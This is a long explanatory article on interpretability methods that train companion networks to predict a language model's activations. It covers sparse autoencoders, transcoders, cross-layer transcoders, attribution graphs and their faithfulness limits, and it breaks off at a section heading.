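# Training a companion network to predict another network's internal activations as a route to interpretability

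## What a companion network predicts, and why that might explain a model

A companion network is a neural network that researchers train to predict, rebuild or describe what goes on inside another neural network, the target model. The target is usually a trained language model, and its weights stay fixed while the companion learns. The method belongs to interpretability, the study of what a network does between its input and its output. Anyone who runs a language model on their own computer can inspect every intermediate value it computes, but these values are "lists of raw numbers" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*), and a person learns almost nothing by looking at them.

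A companion network is meant to get around this problem. Its designers force its predictions to pass through something a person can read, such as a short list of concepts or a few sentences of English. If the predictions are accurate, the readable part presumably captured something about the target network. The main dispute about these methods is how strongly accurate predictions support that inference.

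### Activations and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the contents of each position separately. The list of numbers at a given layer and position is called an activation. For example, if each word is one token in the unfinished sentence "The cat that chased the mice", the model needs the information that the subject is singular at the position of "mice" to continue with "was" and not "were". Attention has to copy that information from the position of "cat", and it is then somewhere in the activation at "mice".

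In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each position in the text has a running list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list as a residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Suppose a model has only three numbers per position, and "mice" starts as (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). The first layer adds (0.6, −0.1, 0), which carries over some information about "cat", and the stream becomes (0.8, 0, 0.5). The second layer adds (0, 0, −0.2), and the stream becomes (0.8, 0, 0.3).

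Real activations are far longer. Elhage and colleagues put the size of the residual stream at hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the open model that Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) used as their target in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. The individual numbers don't have meanings of their own. If you rotated the whole space of the residual stream and adjusted the weights to match, the model would behave exactly as before, so no single coordinate is special. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a lay survey of the field, recounts that researchers first hoped to find one neuron for each concept, but soon learned that concepts correspond to combinations of neurons, with each neuron taking part in many combinations.

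### Scoring a prediction

Squared error is the usual measure of how far a predicted activation is from the true one. It is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two activations. If the true activation is (0.8, 0, 0.3) and the companion outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.3), the squared error is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.05. Training adjusts the companion's weights to reduce the average squared error over a large collection of activations.

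On its own, an average squared error is hard to interpret, because it depends on how large the activations are and how much they vary. Researchers therefore compare it with the error of a trivial predictor that ignores its input and always outputs the mean activation. The result is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (companion's average squared error) / (average squared error of always predicting the mean)

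If always predicting the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the companion reduces that to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The FVE is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a companion no better than the mean. The example is realistic, since *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an FVE of 0.70 for a companion trained on a Qwen model, another open language model.

Predicting what all activations have in common doesn't raise the companion's FVE, because the mean already includes it. Because FVE uses squared error, it also gives more weight to directions in activation space along which the activations vary more. A companion could therefore miss a direction along which they barely differ with almost no loss in FVE, even if the target network depends heavily on that direction.

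### Why the companion needs a readable part

An easy way to get a perfect predictor is to run a second copy of the target on the same text, which reproduces every activation exactly, with an FVE of 1. This wouldn't help anyone understand the target, because the copy is as opaque as the original.

The same problem came up in an exchange beneath *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about a funder's call for interpretability proposals. A commenter suggested training a network to predict the activations of one set of neurons from those of another. Someone replied by asking what one would do with the result if half of a layer explained 40% of the variance in the other half, and a bigger predictor raised this towards 55%. The commenter answered that the prediction loss estimates how much information the two sets of neurons share, and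 that two parts of a network that share little can be studied separately. This measurement helps in deciding how to divide the target network, but it doesn't explain what either part does.

So the companion needs a readable bottleneck, a part that all its information must pass through and that a person can inspect. This idea is adapted from autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain that designers restrict an autoencoder's internal code because the network could simply copy the input if the code were as large. Designers traditionally make the code smaller, but interpretability also requires it to be small in a way that suits a human reader, since a list of 200 numbers is hardly easier to read than a list of 4,096.

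One way to make part of the companion readable is to use a very long list of concepts, only a few of which are active at a time. Huang and colleagues use 32,768 learned concepts, of which their encoder may activate 16 for each token, and then attach a description to every concept. Another way is to use plain text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let through fewer than 500 tokens of English per activation. In both designs, the half of the companion that makes the prediction never receives the original activation. If it did, it could predict from that activation and ignore the readable part. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post by a co-author of *Predictive Concept Decoders*, argues that sparse features are good because people can inspect them, not because they solve the problem of concepts overlapping in the same neurons.

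### Three training tasks, and how a probe differs

Companion networks differ in their inputs and outputs. In the simplest arrangement, the companion receives an activation and reconstructs it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this using a few active features from a large learned set. It describes the target network's activation at one layer and position, but not how the target produced that activation or what it does next.

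A transcoder instead models a step of computation. It receives the input to a layer of the target and predicts the layer's output. Dunefsky (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describes the aim as faithfully approximating an MLP layer, in which many neurons fire at once, with a wider layer in which few do. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) defines a transcoder as computing a sparse vector of *n* numbers from the MLP's input, a vector of *d* numbers, and then predicting the MLP's output from that sparse vector, with *n* much larger than *d*. In one set of transcoders used in that paper, *n* is 163,840. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the technique to models of cell biology, prefers transcoders for tracing how a model works in general because they stand in for a component of the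 model, whereas an SAE only reproduces its hidden states.

The third task is to predict an activation from text. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one language model, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to reproduce the activation from that description alone. Older neuron simulators use a written description of a single neuron to predict how strongly it fires on each word. In both cases, people can read the description, and the score depends on how accurately a network predicts the activations from it.

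All three differ from a linear probe, the oldest and simplest tool in this family, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced. A probe receives an activation and predicts a label. *LPASS* (2025), which uses probes on models that look for security flaws in software, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example label. In a three-neuron illustration from Astral Codex Ten, the activations recorded while the model processes various texts about cats average to something like (0.8, 0, 0.35). That vector defines a direction, and the closer a new activation's direction is to it, the more confidently the probe predicts "cat".

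A probe takes little compute to train, and it is easy to see what it computes. But someone must choose a label beforehand and collect examples of it, and the probe's training does not require it to account for anything else in the activation. A companion that predicts the whole vector needs no labels, because the target's own activations serve as the correct answers. It may also reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the main advantage over methods that need labelled data, because investigators starting an audit often have only a vague idea of why a model behaved as it did, and so have no precise question to test with a probe. A related kind of companion answers a researcher's questions about an activation in ordinary language. It falls somewhere between a probe and a companion that predicts the whole vector, because its training usually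 does need questions with known answers.

### Training a companion or analysing by hand

The alternative to training a companion is to take the target network apart by hand. Elhage and colleagues compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code. They made considerable progress, but only on transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. Companions still require some manual work. Šekrst and Geld point out that an attribution graph, a map of which features contributed to which on the way to an answer, took a great deal of human effort for each prompt, even after researchers had trained the transcoder it depends on.

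The main argument for going further with training is this problem of scale. Huang and colleagues write that explaining networks by hand "is not scalable", whereas predicting a model's behaviour from its activations supplies its own training signal, because any prediction can be checked against what the model did. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes choosing a task that a network could do well only if it had learned something important about the target's internal structure, and training on that task with as much data as possible. What the network has learned is then made available to people, through a bottleneck or by making explanation part of the training objective. More computing power should then produce a better interpreter, as it has produced better language models, and according to the post, the interpreter should surpass humans at understanding the particular model it was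 trained on. A more practical argument is that anyone can read a paragraph of English straight away, whereas an SAE feature means nothing until a person or a model has examined the inputs that activate it and worked out what they share.

Christiano's *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, written before most of these methods existed, takes nearly the opposite view. He argued that interpretability is held back because researchers almost never understand well what is going on, even in small pieces of a network, and that they should not worry much about scale until they do. He thought that if hand analysis ever worked reliably, there was a good chance that the analyst's steps could be automated. His test of understanding was whether researchers could replace a piece of the network with something they understood without losing performance. In his best example, researchers had found a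 group of neurons in a vision model that seemed to detect curves. Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with a hand-written curve detector recovered about half of the loss. Christiano called the evidence preliminary and wanted a replacement that worked at least as well as the original.

A transcoder also replaces a piece of a network, and researchers can measure how much performance survives. But a person wrote the replacement in the curve experiment and knew how it worked, whereas a transcoder is produced by training and people may not understand it. NLAs are even harder to understand, since both halves are full-sized language models. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post critical of the method, objects that one language model is describing another's activations, with no way to trace which part of an activation led to which part of the explanation.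 It supports this by quoting the NLA paper, where Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer is a black box and could in principle draw inferences beyond what the activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. They think SAEs and probes are less able to do this because they apply simple linear operations to the activation.

Advocates of trained companions hope it is enough for people to understand the bottleneck in the middle of the companion. They don't claim that people will understand the whole companion.

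### The argument in four premises

The hope is that a person who reads the bottleneck learns something true about how the target works. Inferring this from a good prediction score requires four premises. Suppose a companion's readable bottleneck contains the phrase "singular subject, verb comes next" for the activation at "mice" in the sentence about the cat.

1. Accuracy: the companion predicts activations closely on new inputs. For sentences that were not in its training data, the vector it produces is near the one the target computes, by squared error or FVE.

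2. Source: the companion does so from what the target holds or computes, and not from its own guesses or memorised cases. "Singular subject" is there because the activation carries that information, and not because the companion, itself trained on a great deal of English, filled in what such sentences usually contain. For a transcoder, the premise requires that it reach the layer's output by the layer's own route.

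3. Meaning: the readable part means to a person what it means to the companion. A reader takes "singular subject" as a statement about grammar. The premise requires that the phrase play that role in the companion's prediction too, and not serve as a code for some other property, such as the length of the sentence.

4. Use: what the readable part describes is what the target acts on. The target picks "was" because of the information that the phrase describes. Researchers can examine this by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the target's activations, here one that should turn the subject plural, and checking whether the next word changes to "were".

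## Sparse networks trained to imitate a layer

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders have almost the same formula, and the readable part of each is a long list of concepts. With a transcoder for every layer, researchers can build a stand-in for much of the target model and trace how it reaches an answer.

### The sparse autoencoder, step by step

Let x be an activation of the target model. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes

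a = ReLU(E·x + b)

E is a matrix with one row per feature. Each row is a direction in activation space, and multiplying it by x measures how far the activation points that way. The numbers in b shift the results, usually downwards, so that they work as thresholds. ReLU, the activation function, replaces every negative result with zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the list a:

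x̂ = D·a + c

Each column of D is the vector that one feature adds when active, and c is a constant vector that the decoder always adds.

In the earlier example, the activation at "mice" is (0.8, 0, 0.3). Three features have the encoder directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), each with a shift of −0.1. Their values before ReLU are 0.7, −0.1 and 0.2, and ReLU turns the −0.1 into 0. If the decoder vectors equal the encoder directions and c is zero, the rebuilt activation is (0.7, 0, 0.2) and the squared error is 0.02.

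Training minimises this error plus a penalty for using features:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i and ‖dᵢ‖ is its length. With λ = 0.1, the penalty in the example is 0.1 × (0.7 + 0.2) = 0.09. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by making all the feature values tiny and the decoder vectors very long, without making anything sparser. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values for each token. Others use JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

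A feature is therefore a pair of vectors, one determining when it is active and the other what it adds. Its label comes later, from the passages on which it is most active. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the target spreads each concept over many neurons, probably because it represents more concepts than it has neurons. An SAE can have far more features than the target has neurons, so each concept may get its own feature.

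### From a state to a step of computation

For a transcoder, x is the input of an MLP and y is the MLP's output:

ŷ = D·ReLU(E·x + b) + c

loss = ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ · Σ aᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Changing the prediction target changes what the features can tell us. If an SAE has a feature for "singular subject" that is active at "mice", the activation there apparently contains that information. An earlier attention layer may have supplied it, or the latest MLP may have computed it. The SAE would look the same in both cases, because its training never involves the layer that produced the activation. A transcoder feature is computed from the MLP's input and helps predict its output, so it amounts to a rule, such as "if the subject is singular, raise the odds of a singular verb". This rule could be wrong about the MLP even if the activation does contain the information. The rule only relates input to output, and the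 MLP may produce the same output by other means, as the next section discusses.

Transcoders also make it easier to follow a computation through several layers. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and that tracing how a feature before an MLP affects one after it means accounting for all of them. A transcoder bypasses those neurons. The influence of one transcoder feature on a later one, along the residual stream, is the first feature's activation on a given input multiplied by a fixed weight. That weight depends only on how well the first feature's decoder vector lines up with the later feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and co-authors trained transcoders on language models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters, and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness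 and human interpretability.

### A small case: one MLP from a story-writing model

*Sparse MLP Distillation*, a research report posted on a forum, describes one of the simplest experiments of this kind. The target was the second of two MLPs in a 33-million-parameter model trained on the TinyStories dataset to write simple stories. The student, an MLP with four times as many hidden neurons, learned to predict the target's outputs from the same inputs, under squared error and a sparsity penalty. The rationale was that two MLPs with the same input-output behaviour are probably "doing the same thing" with the same features.

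The student learned two types of feature. In 29% of its neurons, the output vector pointed in almost exactly the same direction as that of some neuron in the original MLP. The student had four times as many neurons as the original, so this is roughly one copy per original neuron. In one example, the correlation between the copy's activity and the original's was 0.99. These "neuron simulators" were active often and were no easier to interpret than the neurons they copied. The remaining neurons were active more rarely and mostly had recognisable meanings, such as the word "important" in stories where someone learns a valuable lesson.

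The neuron simulators contributed most to reproducing the output, but they were harder to interpret than the sparse features. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how clearly a single rule explained a neuron's activity, the author's average ratings were 1.2 for neuron simulators, 2.8 for sparse features and 3.2 for the features of an autoencoder of the same size. The student's reconstruction error was about three times the autoencoder's, although the autoencoder had an easier task because it started from values the MLP had already computed. A larger penalty made the error worse and left more neurons permanently inactive.

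A commenter who had trained similar students on a four-layer TinyStories model disagreed with the pessimistic conclusion. With a stronger penalty, the neuron simulators almost disappeared and nearly all the neurons still in use seemed interpretable. Removing an MLP raised the language model's loss, and putting the student in its place reversed between 81% and 96% of that increase, depending on the layer. Both results come from tiny models and one person's ratings, so we can't tell from them how common neuron simulators are in general.

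Larger transcoders also contain copies of single neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched a single neuron. In late layers, these copies were a minority of the features but typically accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski view the copies more favourably than the TinyStories report did, because they found that a neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as those of a transcoder feature. Neurons' weaker activations were harder to interpret than those of transcoder features.

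They also ran the model with only the most active neurons of each MLP, correcting the result with one trained linear map. Its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's than when transcoders replaced the MLPs, even though the transcoders had lower reconstruction error. Some of what a transcoder learns to reduce squared error evidently makes little difference to the target's behaviour.

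### Cross-layer transcoders and the replacement model

Consecutive layers often repeat the same computation. In many models the residual stream grows as it passes through the layers, so information written early has to be amplified repeatedly or later additions outweigh it. If every layer has its own transcoder, each repetition appears as a separate feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues report that ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven steps, all of them features for Copenhagen.

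They avoid this with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. At layer ℓ, the features are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)·x(ℓ))

and the predicted MLP output is the sum of what all features up to that layer write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ)·a(1) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ)·a(ℓ)

The loss is the sum of the squared errors at all layers plus a sparsity penalty. Features at layer 1 then replace the chain of Copenhagen features. For that prompt, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But if the target network does amplify its representation of Copenhagen layer by layer, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) won't show it.

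Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A CLT for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

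Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction produces a replacement model, which keeps the original attention layers but computes MLP outputs from features. Ameisen and colleagues tested this with their largest CLT for the 18-layer model and found that the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases. To remove "boring" tokens, the test excluded those that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence. Agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher, since much of it is easy to predict. The 50% figure can't be applied to Haiku, whose CLT had nearly twice the reconstruction error.

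Other figures vary widely. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement on the paper's own prompts. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that image models performed close to their original level when transcoders replaced only late layers, but worse when transcoders replaced all layers for all parts of the image.

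A full replacement does worse than the reconstruction error suggests, partly because errors accumulate. A CLT learns from the original model's activations. In the replacement model, however, its input at layer 10 already includes errors from the layers below, and its training data contained no such inputs.

### Making the replacement exact on one prompt

A replacement model is little help in explaining the original model's answer if it gives a different one. Researchers therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record what it does, and then make two corrections to the replacement model.

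The local replacement model first corrects for reconstruction errors. Suppose the MLP's true output at some layer and position is (0, 0, −0.2) and the CLT predicts (0.05, 0, −0.15). The model adds back the difference, (−0.05, 0, −0.05), as a constant error term at that layer and position. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes the result as a model that passes information to the CLT but preserves the original MLP outputs. Every later layer then receives the same input as in the original model, so errors no longer accumulate.

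The second is to freeze the attention patterns, the numbers that determine how much each token position draws from each earlier one. The local model reuses the recorded patterns instead of computing its own, and also reuses the factors by which the original model rescales the residual stream before each layer. This makes the influence of one feature on another linear, so doubling a feature's activity doubles its direct contribution to each later feature. Freezing isn't needed to get the right answer on the unchanged prompt.

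On this prompt, all activations and outputs of the local replacement model match the original model's exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* notes that this holds only for the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. If someone changes a word in the prompt, these stored constants no longer correspond to anything the original model computes.

Researchers use the local model to draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. An edge from node s to node t has the weight

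A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activity of s and w(s→t) is the strength of all direct linear paths from s to t on this prompt. The weights of the edges into a feature add up to its value before the activation function, so the graph accounts for each feature's activity in full. Such graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

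For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph for Haiku has parallel paths. One uses the last digits and contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. Others use the rough size of the numbers and lead to features for sums around 92. Together the paths favour 95. Nobody had told the researchers to look for this split. Experiments suppressing some of the features mostly supported it, though the resulting wrong answers were not always the ones expected.

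### Imitating only what fine-tuning changed

Companies usually make a finished model by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on selected data. Comparing the two models can show what the extra training changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained a transcoder T for each layer to imitate just this change:

MLP_base(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_target(x)

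The base model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the target was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it fine-tuned to write out long chains of reasoning. The replacement model keeps the target's attention layers but uses the base model's MLPs, with the adapters added. The change that fine-tuning made to the MLPs was much easier to imitate than a whole MLP. The adapters needed between 0.1 and 10 active features per token in each layer, whereas ordinary transcoders typically need 20 to 200.

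Hu and colleagues measured how faithful the outputs were by running the models on 5 million tokens of text the target had generated and counting how often the models' most likely next token differed from the target's.

| Model | Disagreement with the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Target with the old MLPs, no adapters | 28.5% |
| With adapters, 0.1 active features | 13.6% |
| With adapters, 10 active features | 9.2% |
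| Old MLPs retrained without sparsity | 8.5% |

The base model, which has none of the reasoning training, already agrees with the target on about 61% of tokens, so agreement should be compared with such baselines. Hu and colleagues didn't have the target's original training data, so the last row is a rough guide to what was achievable. The densest adapters recovered 19.3 of the 20 points between the model with no adapters and that row.

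They tested the internal states in two ways. First, they measured the squared error between the two models' hidden states, divided by the size of the target's. Second, they replaced only the target's first few layers, only its last few, or a single layer with adapter layers, and measured how much the output changed. The output always changed less than when adapters replaced every layer. If later adapters had been compensating for the errors of earlier ones, replacing only some of the layers should have revealed it.

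The training included a bridging loss, which feeds one model's hidden states through the other's remaining layers and penalises any change in the output. When Hu and colleagues left this term out, the squared error remained very low, but partial replacement disturbed the output much more. Hidden states can thus be close to the target's by squared error and still differ in ways that affect later layers.

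The replacement model can also write long answers by itself, without error terms. On mathematics and science benchmarks, its answers were about as long as the target's, and it typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. But with 1.4 active features, 8.3% of its answers degenerated into repetition and had to be cut short, compared with 0.2% of the target's.

Hu and colleagues used this version to study why reasoning models so often write "Wait" and start checking their work. In one case, the model reached the correct answer, 70, and then wrote "Wait". The attribution graph needed no error nodes because the replacement model had written the text. "Wait" depended mainly on features that promote hesitation words, which in turn depended on features active at formatting tokens in the prompt. The number 70 contributed almost nothing, and there was no adapter feature for doubt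 or verification. But the old MLPs appear in such a graph only as connections between nodes, so any checking they did would not show up as a feature.

Removing all 5,623 features of these two kinds more than halved the answers' length, and accuracy stayed the same on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, a set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. Suppressing the same features in the target model also shortened its answers and slightly reduced its accuracy. This is good evidence that the target model uses what the features describe, at least for this habit in this model.

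### What can be read from a feature graph

Most attribution graphs need error terms, so an exact match with the original network is not evidence that the companion is good. A transcoder that always predicted zero would also match exactly, because the error terms would supply the whole output of every MLP. The useful measure is how much of the answer depends on features and how much on error terms.

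Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that originates in prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient. It is the share of each node's input that doesn't come directly from an error node, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. If a path has five steps, and each node gets 90% of its input from the previous one and 10% from an error node, the completeness score is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

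Published scores show the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61 for one example graph made with a CLT. Ordinary transcoders gave almost the same completeness, 0.78, but a replacement score of only 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.90 and 0.62 for an improved design on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 100 prompts chosen to be hard to predict. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training CLTs, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 on two smaller models. So even in good graphs, between a fifth and two fifths of the influence on the answer starts at nodes that nobody can interpret.

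Error terms can also hide a mismatch between the companion and its target. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) used a CLT trained on one model to analyse a copy in which a single fact had been edited. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by about 0.3 but completeness by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on related facts. The error nodes had absorbed what the CLT could no longer model, so checking only whether the outputs matched would not have revealed the mismatch.

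Sometimes the graph explains little of the model's behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. The graph contained features related to refusal, but it gave no way to trace what had activated them.

Because attention patterns are frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends to a particular word. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph attributes the next word, "Sally", to the earlier "Sally", which is true but not very informative. The model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt", but this step happens in the attention patterns, so the graph leaves it out. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly leaves out how the model recognised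 1945 as the right year. The graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and recognising a familiar name suppresses them, but a graph of active features doesn't include them unless a researcher adds them.

Feature labels can also be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabeled the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, because the passages they had read fit both descriptions. They could correct this by checking every two-digit addition, but no one can check every input for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests.

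A graph provides a detailed hypothesis about which features contributed to one answer, by how much and through which intermediate steps, and it marks the unexplained share. The numbers on its edges are exact for the local replacement model. Researchers have to test whether they also hold for the original model by changing features there and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

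## Matching a layer's output by a different mechanism

Two sorting programs can return the same list through quite different steps. Similarly, a transcoder can match a layer's output through a different computation, because training compares only their outputs. It may satisfy the accuracy premise by predicting the layer almost perfectly, yet fail the source premise because its features describe a computation the layer never performs.

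In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations also match the model's, layer by layer, on a given distribution of data. Accurate transcoders do well by this stricter standard too, because each one predicts the true output of its own layer. But a transcoder replaces a whole MLP in one step, so matching the activations before and after that step doesn't show how the MLP computes its output. A match on one distribution also doesn't guarantee a match on another.

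### A perfect fit with the wrong features

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂), where x₁ measures how French a text is and x₂ measures how much it resembles a recipe. The layer processes each number separately. A companion network trains on only three inputs: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

A faithful companion would have two features, ReLU(x₁), which writes to the first output, and ReLU(x₂), which writes to the second. A rival companion has three:

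- ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), which writes to the first output
- ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁), which writes to the second output
- ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which writes to both

| Input | ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂) | ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Rival's output | Layer's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |

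On the three training inputs, the rival's squared error is zero and its FVE is 1. Its sparsity penalty, which sums each feature's activation times the length of its decoder vector, is also lower. At (1, 1), the two true features each add a penalty of 1, for a total of 2. The rival uses a single feature with an activation of 1 and the decoder vector (1, 1), whose length is √2, so its penalty is about 1.41. At the other two inputs, both companions have a penalty of 1. Training that minimises error plus penalty therefore favours the rival.

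A researcher who checked which inputs activate the third feature would find only French recipes and label the feature that way. The label is correct for the feature, but the layer has no unit for French recipes.

The rival makes errors on new inputs. At (2, 1), it outputs (2, 2) instead of (2, 1), and at (1, 0.5) it outputs (0.5, 0.5) instead of (1, 0.5). If the training data had included enough inputs like these, the rival's errors would have outweighed its advantage in sparsity.

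The rival is also wrong about (1, 1), even though its output there is exact. Its mistake concerns what would happen after a small change. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of its derivatives, with one row per output and one column per input. At (1, 1) the two tables are

layer: [1 0; 0 1]  rival: [1 1; 1 1]

Raising x₁ to 1.1 raises only the layer's first output but both of the rival's outputs. An attribution graph based on the rival would attribute the "French" output partly to the text being a recipe. If someone then made the text less like a recipe to lower the "French" output, that output would not change in the real layer.

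### Memorised data points and matching derivatives

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic's interpretability team, showed that training does produce such features. The imitated layer computes the absolute value of each input number, which takes two ReLU units per number: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. Transcoders trained on this data easily learned the correct pairs of features.

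Olah then made one particular input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), turn up again and again. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature of the form

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

which is active when the input closely resembles p and then outputs the whole of p at once. The layer has nothing corresponding to p. It takes the absolute value of each number and would treat p like any other input. The transcoder's features for the first three numbers had also rotated slightly, so that they were inactive on p. The rival's x₁ − 2x₂ does the same job in the three-point example.

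Such a "datapoint feature" needs both repetition in the data and pressure towards sparsity. Olah varied the two and found that their product determined whether the feature formed. Sparsity matters because the transcoder can handle p with one active feature instead of three. Large collections of text contain many repeated passages, so the condition is easy to meet in practice. Language models probably memorise some of these passages, and a datapoint feature would then correctly describe what the model does. The transcoder's reconstruction error does not show whether the model memorised a passage or only the transcoder did.

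Olah thinks researchers underestimated how much changed when they moved from SAEs, which only describe an activation, to transcoders, which can misrepresent how a layer computes. The possible error is limited because each transcoder has to produce the layer's true output after a single nonlinear step. A network that replaced many layers at once could diverge much further from the original computation.

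Since the wrong features have the wrong derivatives, Olah proposed adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries. In the three-point example, the two tables at (1, 1) differ by 1 in two entries, so the rival's penalty there is 2 and the faithful companion's is 0. With equal weights, this outweighs the rival's 0.59 advantage in sparsity.

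The Jacobian of a real layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has almost 17 million entries, and computing it for every token would take far too much compute. Multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and comparing the results is enough, because the squared difference, averaged over many such vectors, is proportional to the squared difference between the full Jacobians. For v = (1, −1), the layer's Jacobian gives (1, −1) and the rival's gives (0, 0), a squared difference of 2.

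In the toy model, the extra term removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three numbers in p remained slightly rotated. Olah warns that a transcoder could satisfy the term artificially, using features with large weights and very high thresholds. These features would be barely active, so they would add little to the sparsity penalty, but they would have large derivatives. Matching the Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If the target spreads one concept over ten neurons that also take part in other concepts, the Jacobian should contain one large component for the active concept and nine small ones that are by-products of the sharing. A transcoder that matched all ten would reproduce the by-products it was meant to remove. The note contains no experiments on language models, and Olah asks readers to treat it like preliminary results shown at a lab meeting.

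### Where the match with real layers comes from

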